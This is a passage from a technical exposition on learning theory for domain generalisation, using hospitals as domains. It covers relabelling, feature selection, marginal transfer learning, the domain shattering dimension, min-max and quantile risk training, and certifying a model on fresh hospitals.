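1. At each hospital, train a separate classifier on all patients but one, with a method that tolerates random noise at a constant rate.
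2. Use that classifier to relabel the patient left out.
3. Collect the $n$ relabelled patients and train the final model on them.

These $n$ patients are an independent sample from $\bar D$, now with clean labels, so the one-patient reduction applies. To relabel all $n$ patients correctly, the proof requires each local classifier to err on at most a fraction $\delta/(4n)$ of patients. With 100 hospitals and $\delta = 0.05$, that is one in 8,000, so each hospital must supply a lot of data. The paper left open whether an efficient algorithm exists that needs only a constant number of patients from each hospital. With one patient per hospital, the problem becomes the standard Massart noise model, in which every patient has their own noise rate and efficient learning is notoriously hard.

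If a hospital consistently codes borderline kidney injury in its own way, the variation is not random noise. The local classifier would learn that pattern and relabel accordingly.

The second result concerns decision trees, which ask a series of yes/no questions and give a label at each end point, or leaf. Garg and colleagues assume that one unknown tree with at most $s$ leaves labels every patient correctly, and that all patients of a given hospital reach the same leaf. The hospitals are then extremely specialised: everyone at a given hospital has the same label. For each hospital whose patients are ill, the algorithm lists the answers that all $m$ sampled patients share. It calls a new patient ill if they match at least one such list completely. Healthy patients never match, because every list contains all the conditions of a true leaf. An ill patient can fail to match for two reasons.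 Either no training hospital belonged to the patient's leaf, or the sampled patients there happened to share an irrelevant answer. With $p$ yes/no questions, the expected average error is less than

$$\frac{s}{n} + \frac{2p}{m}.$$

With 10 leaves, 200 hospitals, 20 questions and 1,000 patients per hospital, this comes to $0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09$. The first term is the average contribution of hospital types that the training sample missed. A type with probability $r$ is missed with probability $(1-r)^n$, so its expected contribution is $r(1-r)^n$, which is at most $1/n$ for every $r$. The contribution is small because the types most likely to be missed are rare and contain few patients.

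### Keeping the features that work everywhere

The dataset-efficient result is an algorithm for selecting features. It computes each feature's correlation with the label separately at each hospital, keeps only the features whose correlation has absolute value at least $\beta$ at every hospital, and then fits a model to them.

The proof assumes that a robust set of features determines the label exactly and has the same joint distribution at every hospital. Each robust feature must have a correlation above $1.1\beta$, and each non-robust feature must have one below $0.9\beta$ at more than 10% of hospitals. If the measured correlations are exact, a non-robust feature passes the test at $n$ hospitals with probability at most $0.9^n$. With $p$ features, the chance that any non-robust feature passes is at most $p \times 0.9^n$, so $n$ only needs to grow like $\ln(p/\delta)$. The target accuracy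 affects only $m$. Any model built on the robust features has the same error at every hospital, so $\sigma_B = 0$ in the variance formula and patients are interchangeable across hospitals.

Garg and colleagues tested a variant of the algorithm on telling faculty pages from student pages on the websites of computer science departments. They trained on 711 pages from four universities (Cornell, Texas, Washington and Wisconsin) and tested on 2,054 pages from 100 others. The data recorded which of 547 common words each page contained. The baseline selected the words with the strongest overall correlation with the label. The new method also started from the strength of each word's overall correlation, but subtracted twice the standard deviation of the word's correlation across the four universities before selecting. Decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression then learned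 from the selected words. The new method generally had the lower balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on the two kinds of page.

One of the words most strongly correlated with student pages was "19". The files included the time of download, and somebody had downloaded the student pages of some universities at 19:00. The penalty exposed this correlation because it varied so much between universities. A timestamp in a hospital export could mislead a model in the same way.

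The experiment supports the idea behind the method more than it supports the theorem. With 547 features, $p \times 0.9^n$ falls below 5% only once there are at least 89 universities, and the experiment had four. Faculty pages also made up 20–24% of the pages at each training university but 47% of the test set, whereas the theorem's assumptions imply equal shares everywhere. The experiment's penalty does have one advantage over the theorem's rule. The rule tests absolute values, so it passes a feature that points strongly towards illness at half of the hospitals and strongly away from it at the other half. The penalty counts against that feature because its correlation has a large standard deviation.

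### When the new hospital supplies unlabelled records

So far we have used no data from the new hospital. In practice even a small clinic has patient records, though often without reliable labels. Marginal transfer learning, developed by Blanchard and colleagues, uses these records. Instead of one fixed model $h(x)$, it learns a function $f(D_X, x)$ of the patient's record $x$ and the distribution $D_X$ of records at that patient's hospital. The hope is that $D_X$ indicates which prediction rule the hospital needs. For instance, if blood values at a clinic all run slightly high, results from its analyser may need a higher threshold.

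The method requires a measure of similarity between pairs (hospital, patient). It takes the product of two similarity functions, or kernels:

$$k\big((D_X, x), (D'_X, x')\big) = k_P(D_X, D'_X)\; k_X(x, x').$$

The second factor compares two patients. To compare two hospitals, one can use a further patient kernel $k'_X$ and average it over all pairs of patients. Write $S_{AB}$ for the average over pairs with one patient from hospital $A$ and one from $B$. The squared distance between the hospitals is $S_{AA} + S_{BB} - 2S_{AB}$, and $k_P$ can be a Gaussian function that falls as the distance grows. For labels coded as $-1$ and $+1$, a support vector machine with the product kernel predicts the sign of

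$$f(\hat D_{\text{new}}, x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{ij}\, y_{ij}\, k_P(\hat D_i, \hat D_{\text{new}})\, k_X(x_{ij}, x),$$

where training chooses the weights $a_{ij} \ge 0$ and $\hat D$ stands for the sampled records of a hospital. Each training patient thus casts a vote, which counts for more if both the patient and the hospital resemble the new ones. If we set $k_P = 1$ for all pairs, hospitals no longer matter and we are back at pooled training. If $k_P = 0$ for different hospitals, each training hospital has its own model and the new one has none.

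Blanchard and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training loss of every predictor of complexity at most $R$ (its norm) lies close to its expected loss at a new hospital. For Gaussian kernels and a bounded, smooth enough loss, the gap is at most

$$C\left(R\sqrt{\frac{\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{R}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $C$ depends on the loss and the kernels. The first term has $m$ in the denominator, where the variance formula had $nm$. The learner knows each hospital's patient distribution only through $m$ sampled records, and records from other hospitals do not sharpen that picture. The other two terms shrink only with the number of hospitals.

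They also prove that the method is consistent, meaning that its average loss approaches the lowest that any function of $(D_X, x)$ can achieve as $n$ and $m$ grow together at suitable rates, provided the kernels are rich enough. Both results make the idealised assumption that the new hospital's patient distribution is known exactly, and the consistency theorem gives no rate of convergence. Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*, proved a rate for a different algorithm, assuming that a hospital's best prediction rule is a linear operator applied to its patient distribution, plus noise. Their bound on the excess squared error falls at a rate between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$, but it includes a factor of $\ln(4/\delta)/\delta^2$. At $\delta = 0.05$ this factor is about 1,750, so the bound is informative only with very many hospitals.

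The method works best when $D(x)$ determines $D(y \mid x)$. The best $f$ then does as well at almost every hospital as the best rule for that hospital, even without labels from it. Blanchard and colleagues built an artificial example in which each domain's points fill an ellipse at a random angle and a point's label depends on which side of the long axis it lies, so the unlabelled points are enough to identify the rule. With 16 to 256 training domains, pooled training did no better than guessing, while marginal transfer improved as the number of domains and points increased.

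Marginal transfer's advantage on medical data was smaller but fairly consistent. One task was to predict a clinician's symptom score for people with early Parkinson's disease who were outside the training set, using a dataset of 42 people with about 200 voice recordings each. Marginal transfer had clearly lower error than pooling. On blood-cell measurements from 30 people, with 10 held out for testing, it had lower error in nearly all combinations of 5 to 20 training subjects and 32 to 16,384 cells per subject. The domains in these experiments were people, though, so the results do not show how much a hospital's patient mix reveals about its labels.

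### Same patients, opposite labels

Unlabelled records cannot distinguish two hospitals that have the same mix of patients but opposite labels, because any function $f(D_X, x)$ receives identical inputs at both. If $P$ selects each of these two with probability $1/2$, every predictor that has no labels from the new hospital has an average error of exactly $1/2$, however much training data there is.

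Realistic disagreements between hospitals force a smaller average error. Suppose 30% of hospitals code borderline kidney injury differently from the rest, these cases make up 10% of patients everywhere, and nothing else in the records reveals how a hospital codes them. The average error then cannot fall below 3%. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) prove a general lower bound of this kind in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, for models that see only the patient's record. When the record and hospital together determine the label, the average logarithmic loss is at least the information that the hospital's identity adds about the label once the record is known. Marginal transfer can get below that bound only to the extent that unlabelled records reveal the relevant difference.

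Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, make this precise with two necessary conditions. For other patients' records to improve the best possible prediction, they must reveal something about the hospital that the single record does not. And the hospital must matter for the label once the record is known. The pair with opposite labels fails the first condition. So does a brain scan whose margin already shows which make of scanner produced it, because the model can read off the make without any other scans. Covariate shift fails the second condition, since $D(y \mid x)$ is the same everywhere. (A model too simple to represent the true relation might still gain.)

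Meeting both conditions does not guarantee an improvement. Suppose hospitals differ in scanner and in coding habit, and the two are unrelated. A batch of scans then reveals the scanner but not the habit, and only the habit affects the label. If the batch fully identifies the hospital type, however, the second condition is enough to guarantee an improvement.

A batch of records can also show that a hospital is unfamiliar when a single record cannot. Müller and colleagues trained a model of bicycle rentals on every season except winter. Using sets of records, it distinguished winter from the other seasons with an AUC of 100%, compared with 58% for a detector that used single records. Its rental predictions were still poor in winter, with a squared error of 5.7, compared with 2.1 in the training seasons. A hospital identified as unfamiliar in this way would have reason to collect labels before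 using the model. Blanchard and colleagues suggest starting from the marginal-transfer predictor and adjusting it with a few local labels.

### What an average hides

The earlier model has an average error of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 between hospitals. Under a $P$ that fits these figures, half of all hospitals could have an error of 0.15 and half 0.25, or 99% could have an error of about 0.195 and the remaining 1% an error of 0.70. The variance formula gives the same standard error of 0.016 in both cases. In the second case, a sample of ten hospitals contains none of the bad ones with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, and the measured errors would then look almost identical.

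The average also depends on how $P$ weights hospitals. Suppose 90 small hospitals have an error of 0.30 and 10 large ones, each with ten times as many patients, have an error of 0.10. If every hospital is equally likely to be drawn, the average error is 0.28. If the chance is proportional to the number of patients, it is 0.19. Neither average matches the error at any individual hospital, but the first is closer to what the manager of a randomly chosen hospital should expect, and the second is the rate a health ministry would find by counting mistakes across all patients.

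Pooled training with equal numbers of patients per hospital optimises the first average but, like model B in the toy example, may do so by performing worse at some hospitals. Dong and colleagues criticise average-case training for this lack of robustness, but they consider worst-case training too conservative. Limiting the share of hospitals with high error falls between these two approaches.

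## How many hospitals must be seen before most new ones are served well?

Suppose a team is choosing among 1,000 models and knows each model's exact error at $n$ training hospitals. It wants to meet the most-hospitals goal, an error of at most $\tau$ at all but a share $\gamma$ of new hospitals. It therefore rejects every model whose error exceeds $\tau$ at any training hospital. The danger is that a bad model passes by luck. If a model fails at more than a share $\gamma$ of the hospitals in $P$, it passes $n$ independent draws with probability at most $(1-\gamma)^n$. For a hypothesis class $H$ with $|H|$ models, the probability that any such model passes is at most

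$$|H|\,(1-\gamma)^n \le |H|\,e^{-\gamma n},$$

which is at most $\delta$ once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma}.$$

For 1,000 models, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 100 hospitals. By the same argument, the upper bound on the share of bad hospitals is 18% with 50 hospitals and 63% with ten. Increasing the class to a million models raises the requirement only to 169 hospitals, whereas keeping 1,000 models and lowering $\gamma$ to 0.01 raises it to 991.

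Meeting the average goal required about 2,120 hospitals for the same 1,000 models and a margin of 0.05. That calculation had to estimate every model's average error, so the number of hospitals grows with the inverse square of the margin. Here one failure is enough to reject a model, so the number grows only with $1/\gamma$. This reduction depends on at least one model passing at every hospital seen, and a universal predictor would meet this condition.

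### Allowing for measurement error

In practice the team measures errors on finite samples, and most hypothesis classes are infinite. Dwork and colleagues dealt with both complications in 2025. Let $\tau^\star$ be the lowest error threshold that some model in the class meets at every hospital that $P$ produces (strictly, with probability 1). A model $h^\star$ that meets it is a universal predictor. Their only assumption about how hospitals are related is that $\tau^\star$ is reasonably small.

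Suppose that every measured error is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Min-max training returns the model $\hat h$ with the lowest worst measured error, so $\hat h$ does at least as well on this measure as $h^\star$. At each training hospital $D$, therefore,

$$\mathrm{err}_D(\hat h) < \max_i \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{D_i}(\hat h) + \varepsilon \le \max_i \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{D_i}(h^\star) + \varepsilon < \tau^\star + 2\varepsilon.$$

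If $\tau^\star = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the true error of $\hat h$ is below 0.25 at every training hospital. This leaves a margin $\alpha = 0.05$ below a threshold of $\tau = 0.3$. In general the theorem requires $\tau^\star \le \tau - \alpha - 2\varepsilon$.

By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the errors of 1,000 models at 100 hospitals takes about 12,200 labelled patients per hospital, or 1.2 million in total, for all 100,000 measurements to be within 0.025 of the true errors with probability 95%. For an infinite class of models, the number per hospital is of order $(v + \log(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $v$ is the VC dimension.

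### The domain shattering dimension

For an infinite class, $\ln|H|$ is infinite, so counting models gives no useful bound. But many models succeed at exactly the same hospitals, so it is enough to count the distinct patterns of success and failure. The domain shattering dimension measures how varied these patterns can be.

A class $\alpha$-shatters a set $S$ of hospitals at threshold $\tau$ if, for every subset $E \subseteq S$, it contains a model $h_E$ with

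$$\mathrm{err}_D(h_E) < \tau - \alpha \ \text{ for } D \in E, \qquad \mathrm{err}_D(h_E) > \tau \ \text{ for } D \in S \setminus E.$$

The domain shattering dimension $g$ is the size of the largest set of possible hospitals that the class shatters in this way.

For example, each rule might predict kidney injury when the creatinine level is at least $i$, with creatinine grouped into levels 0 to 3. At hospital 1, 20% of patients are at level 2, and all of them have kidney injury. The other 80% are at level 0, and a quarter of them have kidney injury. At hospital 2, 60% of patients are at level 0 and have healthy kidneys. Another 20% are frail, with little muscle, and are at level 1 despite having kidney injury. The remaining 20% are muscular and are at level 3 despite having healthy kidneys.

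| Rule | Error at hospital 1 | Error at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or above | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Level 2 or above | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Level 3 or above | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nobody | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the four rules produce all four patterns of success and failure, so $g = 2$ for these two hospitals, even though the class has VC dimension 1. If $\tau$ is 0.45, every rule succeeds at both hospitals, so $g = 0$.

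Learning theory already had a similar measure, the fat-shattering dimension, but it allows a different threshold at each hospital. Dwork and colleagues fix one threshold because the older measure can overstate the number of hospitals needed. For example, if every model in the class has an error below 0.3 at every hospital, a team with a threshold of 0.3 needs no training hospitals. The models' errors might still fall above and below 0.1 in every possible pattern across hospitals, which would raise the fat-shattering dimension.

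### The guarantee and its proof

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, min-max training returns a model that satisfies

$$\Pr_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(\hat h) > \tau] \le O\!\left(\frac{g\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The proof treats each hospital as a single data point. For each model $h$, define

$$f_h(D) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{err}_D(h) > \tau,\\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{err}_D(h) < \tau - \alpha,\\ \bot & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

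where $\bot$ means "undefined". Such a function is a partial concept, and the VC dimension of the class of all $f_h$ is exactly $g$. The min-max model has the value 0 at every training hospital. What remains is to bound how often it has the value 1 at new hospitals.

1. Imagine drawing $n$ further hospitals from $P$. If a model has the value 1 at more than a share $\gamma$ of all hospitals, then with probability at least $1/2$ it has the value 1 at more than $\gamma n/2$ of the extra ones, provided $n$ is large compared with $1/\gamma$.
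2. Put all $2n$ hospitals together and split them at random into a training half and an extra half. This is equivalent to drawing the two halves separately.
3. By a 2022 lemma of Alon and colleagues, one can fill in the undefined values so that the whole class produces at most $(2n)^{O(g \log 2n)}$ patterns of 0 and 1 on these hospitals.
4. For any one pattern with more than $\gamma n/2$ ones, the probability that every one of them lands in the extra half is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^n$. Multiply this by the number of patterns.

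The last step repeats the counting argument for finite classes, but counts patterns instead of models. The logarithm of the number of patterns, which is of order $g\log^2 n$, replaces $\ln|H|$.

The argument covers every model in the class, so the team can check part of the assumption afterwards. If the worst measured error of $\hat h$ is at most $\tau - \alpha - \varepsilon$, then $\hat h$ passes and the bound applies. The universal predictor only guarantees in advance that $\hat h$ will pass.

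Min-max training doesn't use $\tau$ or $\alpha$ either, so the same trained model has a range of guarantees. If $\tau$ and $\alpha$ rise together, neither $g$ nor the bound on the share of hospitals above the threshold can increase. The algorithm and the proof don't require binary labels, so both extend to diagnoses with several categories and to numerical predictions.

### Can another algorithm manage with fewer hospitals?

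Dwork and colleagues also prove that a share of order $(g + \log(1/\delta))/n$ is unavoidable. This lower bound matches the upper bound apart from the factor $\log^2 n$, but it has two qualifications.

One concerns the family of possible hospitals. If no two hospitals share any kind of patient and the algorithm knows the list of possible hospitals, though not which of them $P$ favours, it can return the model that is best at all of them without any training data, even if $g$ is large. To exclude such cases, the proof adds to the family a hospital $D_0$, where every model in the class is always right, and a mirror hospital for each of the $g$ shattered hospitals $D_i$. A share $\lambda = (\tau-\alpha)/(1-\tau)$ of a mirror hospital's patients come from $D_i$ with their labels reversed, and the rest come from $D_0$. These additions leave $g$ unchanged.

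The lower bound also applies only to a stricter threshold. With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is about 0.36. A model with error $e$ at $D_i$ has an error of at least $\lambda(1-e)$ at the mirror hospital, so no model has an error below 0.263 at both. The proof shows that thresholds below 0.263 require many hospitals, but it does not settle the range from 0.263 to 0.3.

A coin toss for each $i$ decides whether $P$ includes $D_i$ or its mirror. Let these $g$ hospitals have a total probability of $4\gamma$ and let $D_0$ have the rest. Because the class shatters the original hospitals, some model has an error below 0.25 at every hospital, whatever the results of the tosses. But the algorithm learns the result of a toss only by drawing that hospital. If more than half of the $g$ hospitals are never drawn, then with probability at least $1/2$ the algorithm's model fails at more than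 a share $\gamma$ of new hospitals. On average, $4\gamma n$ of the $n$ draws are from these $g$ hospitals, so $n$ must be at least $g/(16\gamma)$ if $\delta$ is below $1/4$.

For $g = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this lower bound is only seven hospitals. The upper bound has an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms natural, the upper bound would be about 8,150 hospitals at $\delta = 0.05$. The theory establishes how the required number grows with $g$ and $1/\gamma$, but a health ministry could not use it to set a recruitment target.

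### Flexible models and the need for a margin

The worked example showed that $g$ can exceed the VC dimension. For rules with a single cut-off, we can limit $g$ by counting how often each hospital switches between success and failure as the cut-off moves. When the cut-off passes a group of patients, the hospital's error changes by at most that group's share of its patients, so the changes add up to at most 1. Each switch requires a change of more than $\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ a hospital can switch at most 19 times. Shattering $k$ hospitals requires $2^k$ patterns, and so at least $2^k - 1$ switches in total. Seven hospitals allow $7 \times 19 = 133$ switches, enough for the required 127, but eight allow only 152 and require 255, so $g \le 7$. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.001 raises this limit only to 13.

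For every class of VC dimension $v$, Dwork and colleagues prove

$$g = O(v\log(1/\alpha)).$$

If the class shatters $k$ hospitals, it contains $2^k$ models, any two of which differ in error by more than $\alpha$ at one of these hospitals. A sample of order $k/\alpha^2$ patients from each hospital is enough to preserve these differences, so the $2^k$ models all label the combined sample differently. A class of VC dimension $v$ can label $N$ patients in at most $(eN/v)^v$ ways when $N \ge v$. With $N$ as the size of the combined sample, $2^k$ cannot exceed this number, which gives the bound. The bound is tight up to a constant factor, because for every $v$ some class and family of hospitals reach it. The construction uses cut-off rules like those in the table, and the labels at each hospital alternate between ill and healthy as the measured value rises.

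Any class that is learnable at a single hospital and contains a universal predictor can therefore meet the goal of serving most new hospitals well, given enough hospitals drawn from $P$.

The bound grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and related work suggests that this difficulty is real. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, studied a similar dimension without a margin. Their models may return several labels for one patient. A model fails at a hospital if, for some label, it omits that label for at least a fixed share of the patients who have it. With two labels and one measurement, linear models can shatter at most four hospitals. With two or more measurements there is no limit, so no finite number of training hospitals ensures, for every meta-distribution, that success rates at those hospitals reflect success rates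 at new ones.

Tsibulsky and colleagues obtain a finite number by assuming that the measurements of patients with a given label are normally distributed, with a covariance matrix that differs between hospitals only by a scale factor. For $K$ labels and $p$ measurements, the number of hospitals needed to limit the share of failures to $\gamma$ is then of order $K^2(p + \log(K/\delta))/\gamma^2$. This assumption is strong, because blood values are often skewed. Dwork's group uses a margin instead, which avoids any such restriction on hospitals but requires a universal predictor that beats the threshold by more than $\alpha$.

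### Similar hospitals make the problem easier

The VC bound on $g$ holds even for the worst possible family of hospitals. If the models disagree only about newborns and every hospital treats only adults, then $g = 0$ however flexible the model class is.

More realistically, suppose 2,000 hospitals fall into six groups, for instance by scanner and coding practice. Suppose also that each group has a typical hospital, and that every model's error at any other hospital in the group is within $\alpha/2$ of its error at the typical one. A model's errors at two hospitals in the same group then differ by at most $\alpha$, so a model with an error below $\tau - \alpha$ at one has an error below $\tau$ at the other. The class therefore cannot shatter two hospitals from the same group, and $g$ is at most six. The team can use min-max training without knowing that the groups exist.

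Dwork and colleagues also consider hospitals that label patients by the same rule and differ only moderately in which patients they see. Suppose each kind of patient is between 0.9 and 1.11 times as common at every hospital as in some reference population. A model's error at one hospital is then at most 1.23 times its error at another. If either error is at most 0.3, the two differ by at most 0.07. With a margin of 0.07, the class therefore cannot shatter any pair of hospitals, so $g$ is at most 1.

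Nobody has a general method for calculating $g$ or estimating it from data. A team that believes its six groups are correct can use six as an upper bound on $g$, but it has to base that belief on knowledge of the hospitals.

### Why low pooled error is not enough

The proof requires a model with low error at every training hospital, and pooled training doesn't ensure this. If a universal predictor has error $\tau^\star$ at every hospital, the model with the lowest average error has an average of at most $\tau^\star$. But by the earlier Markov bound, that model may still have an error of $\tau$ or more at up to a fraction $\tau^\star/\tau$ of hospitals, which is two thirds when $\tau^\star = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.3$. Training on more hospitals may not help, as the toy example with models A and B showed.

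But if $\tau^\star$ is 0.01, the share is at most about 3%, so pooled training is also a sensible choice for the goal of serving most hospitals well.

A single hospital with bad labels can make min-max training fail. Suppose one of 100 hospitals exports its labels in the wrong order, so that they are no better than coin tosses. Every model then has an error of $1/2$ there. If that is the worst hospital for every model, min-max training chooses between models based on noise and ignores the other 99 hospitals.

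### Fewer labelled patients

*Rural Readiness*, which mainly concerns hospitals chosen by an adversary, also contains a result for hospitals drawn from $P$. Dwork and colleagues accept any model whose error is at most $\beta$ at all but a share $\gamma_0$ of the training hospitals. A model may therefore fail at the hospital with scrambled labels and still be acceptable. To find such a model, they use small batches of patients:

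1. Choose one of the $n$ training hospitals at random and draw a small batch of its labelled patients.
2. For each model, record whether its error on the batch exceeds $(\tau^\star + \beta)/2$.
3. Repeat this many times, and return the model that exceeded the cut-off least often.

A universal predictor rarely exceeds the cut-off. A model with an error above $\beta$ at more than a share $\gamma_0$ of the training hospitals does so noticeably more often. The algorithm never needs a precise estimate of any model's error at any particular hospital. For a constant $\gamma_0$, it needs a total number of labelled patients of order

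$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\tau^\star)^2}\left(v\log\frac{e\beta}{(\beta-\tau^\star)^2} + \log(1/\delta)\right),$$

which does not contain $n$. If $n$ is large, some hospitals may not supply a single patient. The min-max procedure needs accurate estimates at every hospital, so its total is roughly $n$ times $v$. In the example with 1,000 models, going from 100 to 1,000 hospitals raises that total from 1.2 million patients to 14 million.

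The accepted models must also work at new hospitals. Write $a = (g\log^2(2n) + \log(2/\delta))/n$, where $g$ now refers to the threshold $\beta + \eta$ and the margin $\eta/2$ for some chosen $\eta > 0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every acceptable model satisfies

$$\Pr_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h) > \beta + \eta] \le \gamma_0 + C\left(\sqrt{\gamma_0\, a} + a\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The number of hospitals must still be large enough to make $a$ small, so the saving is only in labels. The added $\gamma_0$ is the price of ignoring some training hospitals. To bring the final share down to $\zeta$, a team has to choose $\gamma_0$ of the same order as $\zeta$, and the number of labels then grows like $1/\zeta$.

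The bound applies to each acceptable model separately. Different models may fail at different hospitals, so any given new hospital could be one where some acceptable model fails. The search for an acceptable model also assumes that a universal predictor exists for all the training hospitals, including any with scrambled labels. The comparison is with the 2025 analysis of min-max training, and Dwork and colleagues don't claim that every earlier method must use $n$ times as many labels.

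### Fixing the share and minimising the threshold

A team may find it easier to say "nine hospitals in ten" than to name a tolerable error. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, therefore fix the share $\gamma$ and look for the model with the lowest threshold. Write $R_D(h)$ for the risk of $h$ at hospital $D$, which can be its error or any other average loss. Quantile risk minimisation solves

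$$\min_h Q_h(1-\gamma), \qquad Q_h(s) = \min\{t : \Pr_{D\sim P}[R_D(h) \le t] \ge s\}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the worst case, apart from hospitals with probability zero. Setting $\gamma = 1/2$ gives the median hospital, which is the same as the average goal if every model's mean and median risk are equal.

Hospitals can differ in many ways, but for any given model those differences reduce to a one-dimensional distribution of risks, so the algorithm only has to estimate that distribution. It places a small bell curve around the risk measured at each training hospital, averages the curves, finds the quantile of the result, and adjusts the model to lower that quantile.

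For example, suppose a model's errors at ten hospitals are 0.12, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.28. A standard rule sets the width of each bell curve to $(4/(3n))^{1/5}$ times the standard deviation of the errors, which gives a width of 0.033. The estimated 95% quantile is then 0.29 and the 99% quantile 0.33. Without smoothing, neither estimate could exceed 0.28, the highest error seen so far, even though a new hospital could have a higher one. But the 0.33 estimate depends on the shape of the bell curves, because ten hospitals provide almost no information about the worst 1%.

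If the risks are instead modelled as normally distributed, the quantile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation across hospitals. The multiple is 1.28 for the 90% quantile and 2.33 for the 99% quantile. Aiming at a higher quantile therefore penalises uneven performance more and, as the quantile approaches 100%, favours models with the same risk at every hospital.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the training data, every model in the class satisfies

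$$\left|\,Q_h(1-\gamma-\varepsilon_2) - \hat Q_h(1-\gamma)\,\right| \le \varepsilon_1,$$

where $\hat Q_h$ is the estimated quantile. The error $\varepsilon_1$ shrinks with the number of patients per hospital and $\varepsilon_2$ with the number of hospitals. Too few patients thus make the threshold inaccurate, while too few hospitals make the share inaccurate. The guarantee doesn't require a universal predictor, but its exact size depends on the hypothesis class and on assumptions about the possible risk distributions, and the bound is tight only with many hospitals.

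### How quantile training performed

In a simulated regression problem with 1,000 domains and 200,000 samples in each, the model trained for a given quantile had the lowest risk at that quantile. With fewer domains, the estimated quantiles became less accurate.

The most informative test used photographs from wildlife cameras and treated each camera as a domain. The task was to identify 182 animal species, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. Risk here is an average loss and can exceed 1.

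| Training method | Mean risk | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Quantile, level 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| Quantile, level 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, level 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% or 99% quantile gave the lowest risk at that quantile. These models also had lower average risk than pooled training, which the theory doesn't predict. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or may not come from the same distribution as the training cameras. Either explanation would also make the test weaker evidence for the guarantee.

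On a dataset of molecules with 44,930 training domains, quantile training barely changed the mean risk (0.053 at level 0.99, against 0.051 for pooled training) or the 99% quantile (0.46 against 0.49), but it reduced the worst risk from 16.04 to 7.16. The test domains contained only 3.6 molecules on average, so a very high risk in one of them may reflect a couple of hard molecules. The published table also includes other methods, but its figures for them cannot be right, since one method's lowest risk, for instance, is higher than its mean.

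Another test used handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue. Red digits belonged to the first class 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Pooled training was 27.9% accurate. Quantile training reached 53.4% from a random start and 71.4% when it started from a pooled model, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on grey digits. The sampling guarantee cannot explain this success, because there were only two training domains and the test domain was chosen to reverse the pattern. The success depends on the shape of a digit being equally informative in all three domains.

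For medicine, Eastwood and colleagues propose selecting 100 US hospitals at random, collecting and labelling their data, training for the chosen quantile, and using the model at all US hospitals. They acknowledge that hospitals are rarely independent, since they share funders and suppliers, but selecting them at random would bring the data closer to meeting the assumption. If the team were choosing among 1,000 models, one of which met the threshold everywhere, 100 hospitals would also be enough by the count at the start of this section for $\gamma = 0.1$.

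### If no model works everywhere

A universal predictor may not exist. As shown earlier, if two hospitals have the same mix of patients but label a share $q$ of them differently, any model's errors at the two hospitals sum to at least $q$, so $\tau^\star$ is at least $q/2$. This lower bound is only 0.05 if the hospitals disagree just on the 10% of patients with borderline kidney injury, but if they disagree on 80% of patients, no model has an error below 0.4 at both.

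The team can still count failures by recording, for each of the 1,000 models, the share of training hospitals where the error exceeds $\tau$. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 530 hospitals are enough for all 1,000 measured shares to be within 0.1 of the true ones with probability 95%. If the best model fails at 3% of the training hospitals, the team can promise that it will fail at no more than 13% of new ones. With a universal predictor, 100 hospitals would have been enough to promise a failure rate of at most 10%.

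A richer hypothesis class sometimes helps, because it may contain a universal predictor that the smaller class lacks. But it can also have a larger $g$, in which case it needs more hospitals. How best to make this trade-off is an open problem. A richer class also cannot remove a disagreement between hospitals if the patient's record contains no sign of it.

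## How can a finished model be certified for hospitals it has not seen?

The guarantees so far must hold for whichever model the learning algorithm returns, so they have to allow for every model it could have returned. Checking a finished model is much easier. Suppose a team trains a model $h$, freezes it, and then draws $k$ fresh hospitals from the meta-distribution $P$. How the team trained $h$ no longer matters, and neither do the hypothesis class, its VC dimension or its domain shattering dimension. The model fails at a hospital if its error there is above $\tau$, which happens at some unknown share $\gamma$ of the hospitals in $P$. It therefore fails at each fresh hospital independently with probability $\gamma$.

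### Testing on fresh hospitals

The probability that none of the $k$ hospitals fails is $(1-\gamma)^k$. If this is below $\delta$ for some value of $\gamma$, the team can reject that value after a run without failures. The values that remain satisfy

$$\gamma \le 1 - \delta^{1/k}.$$

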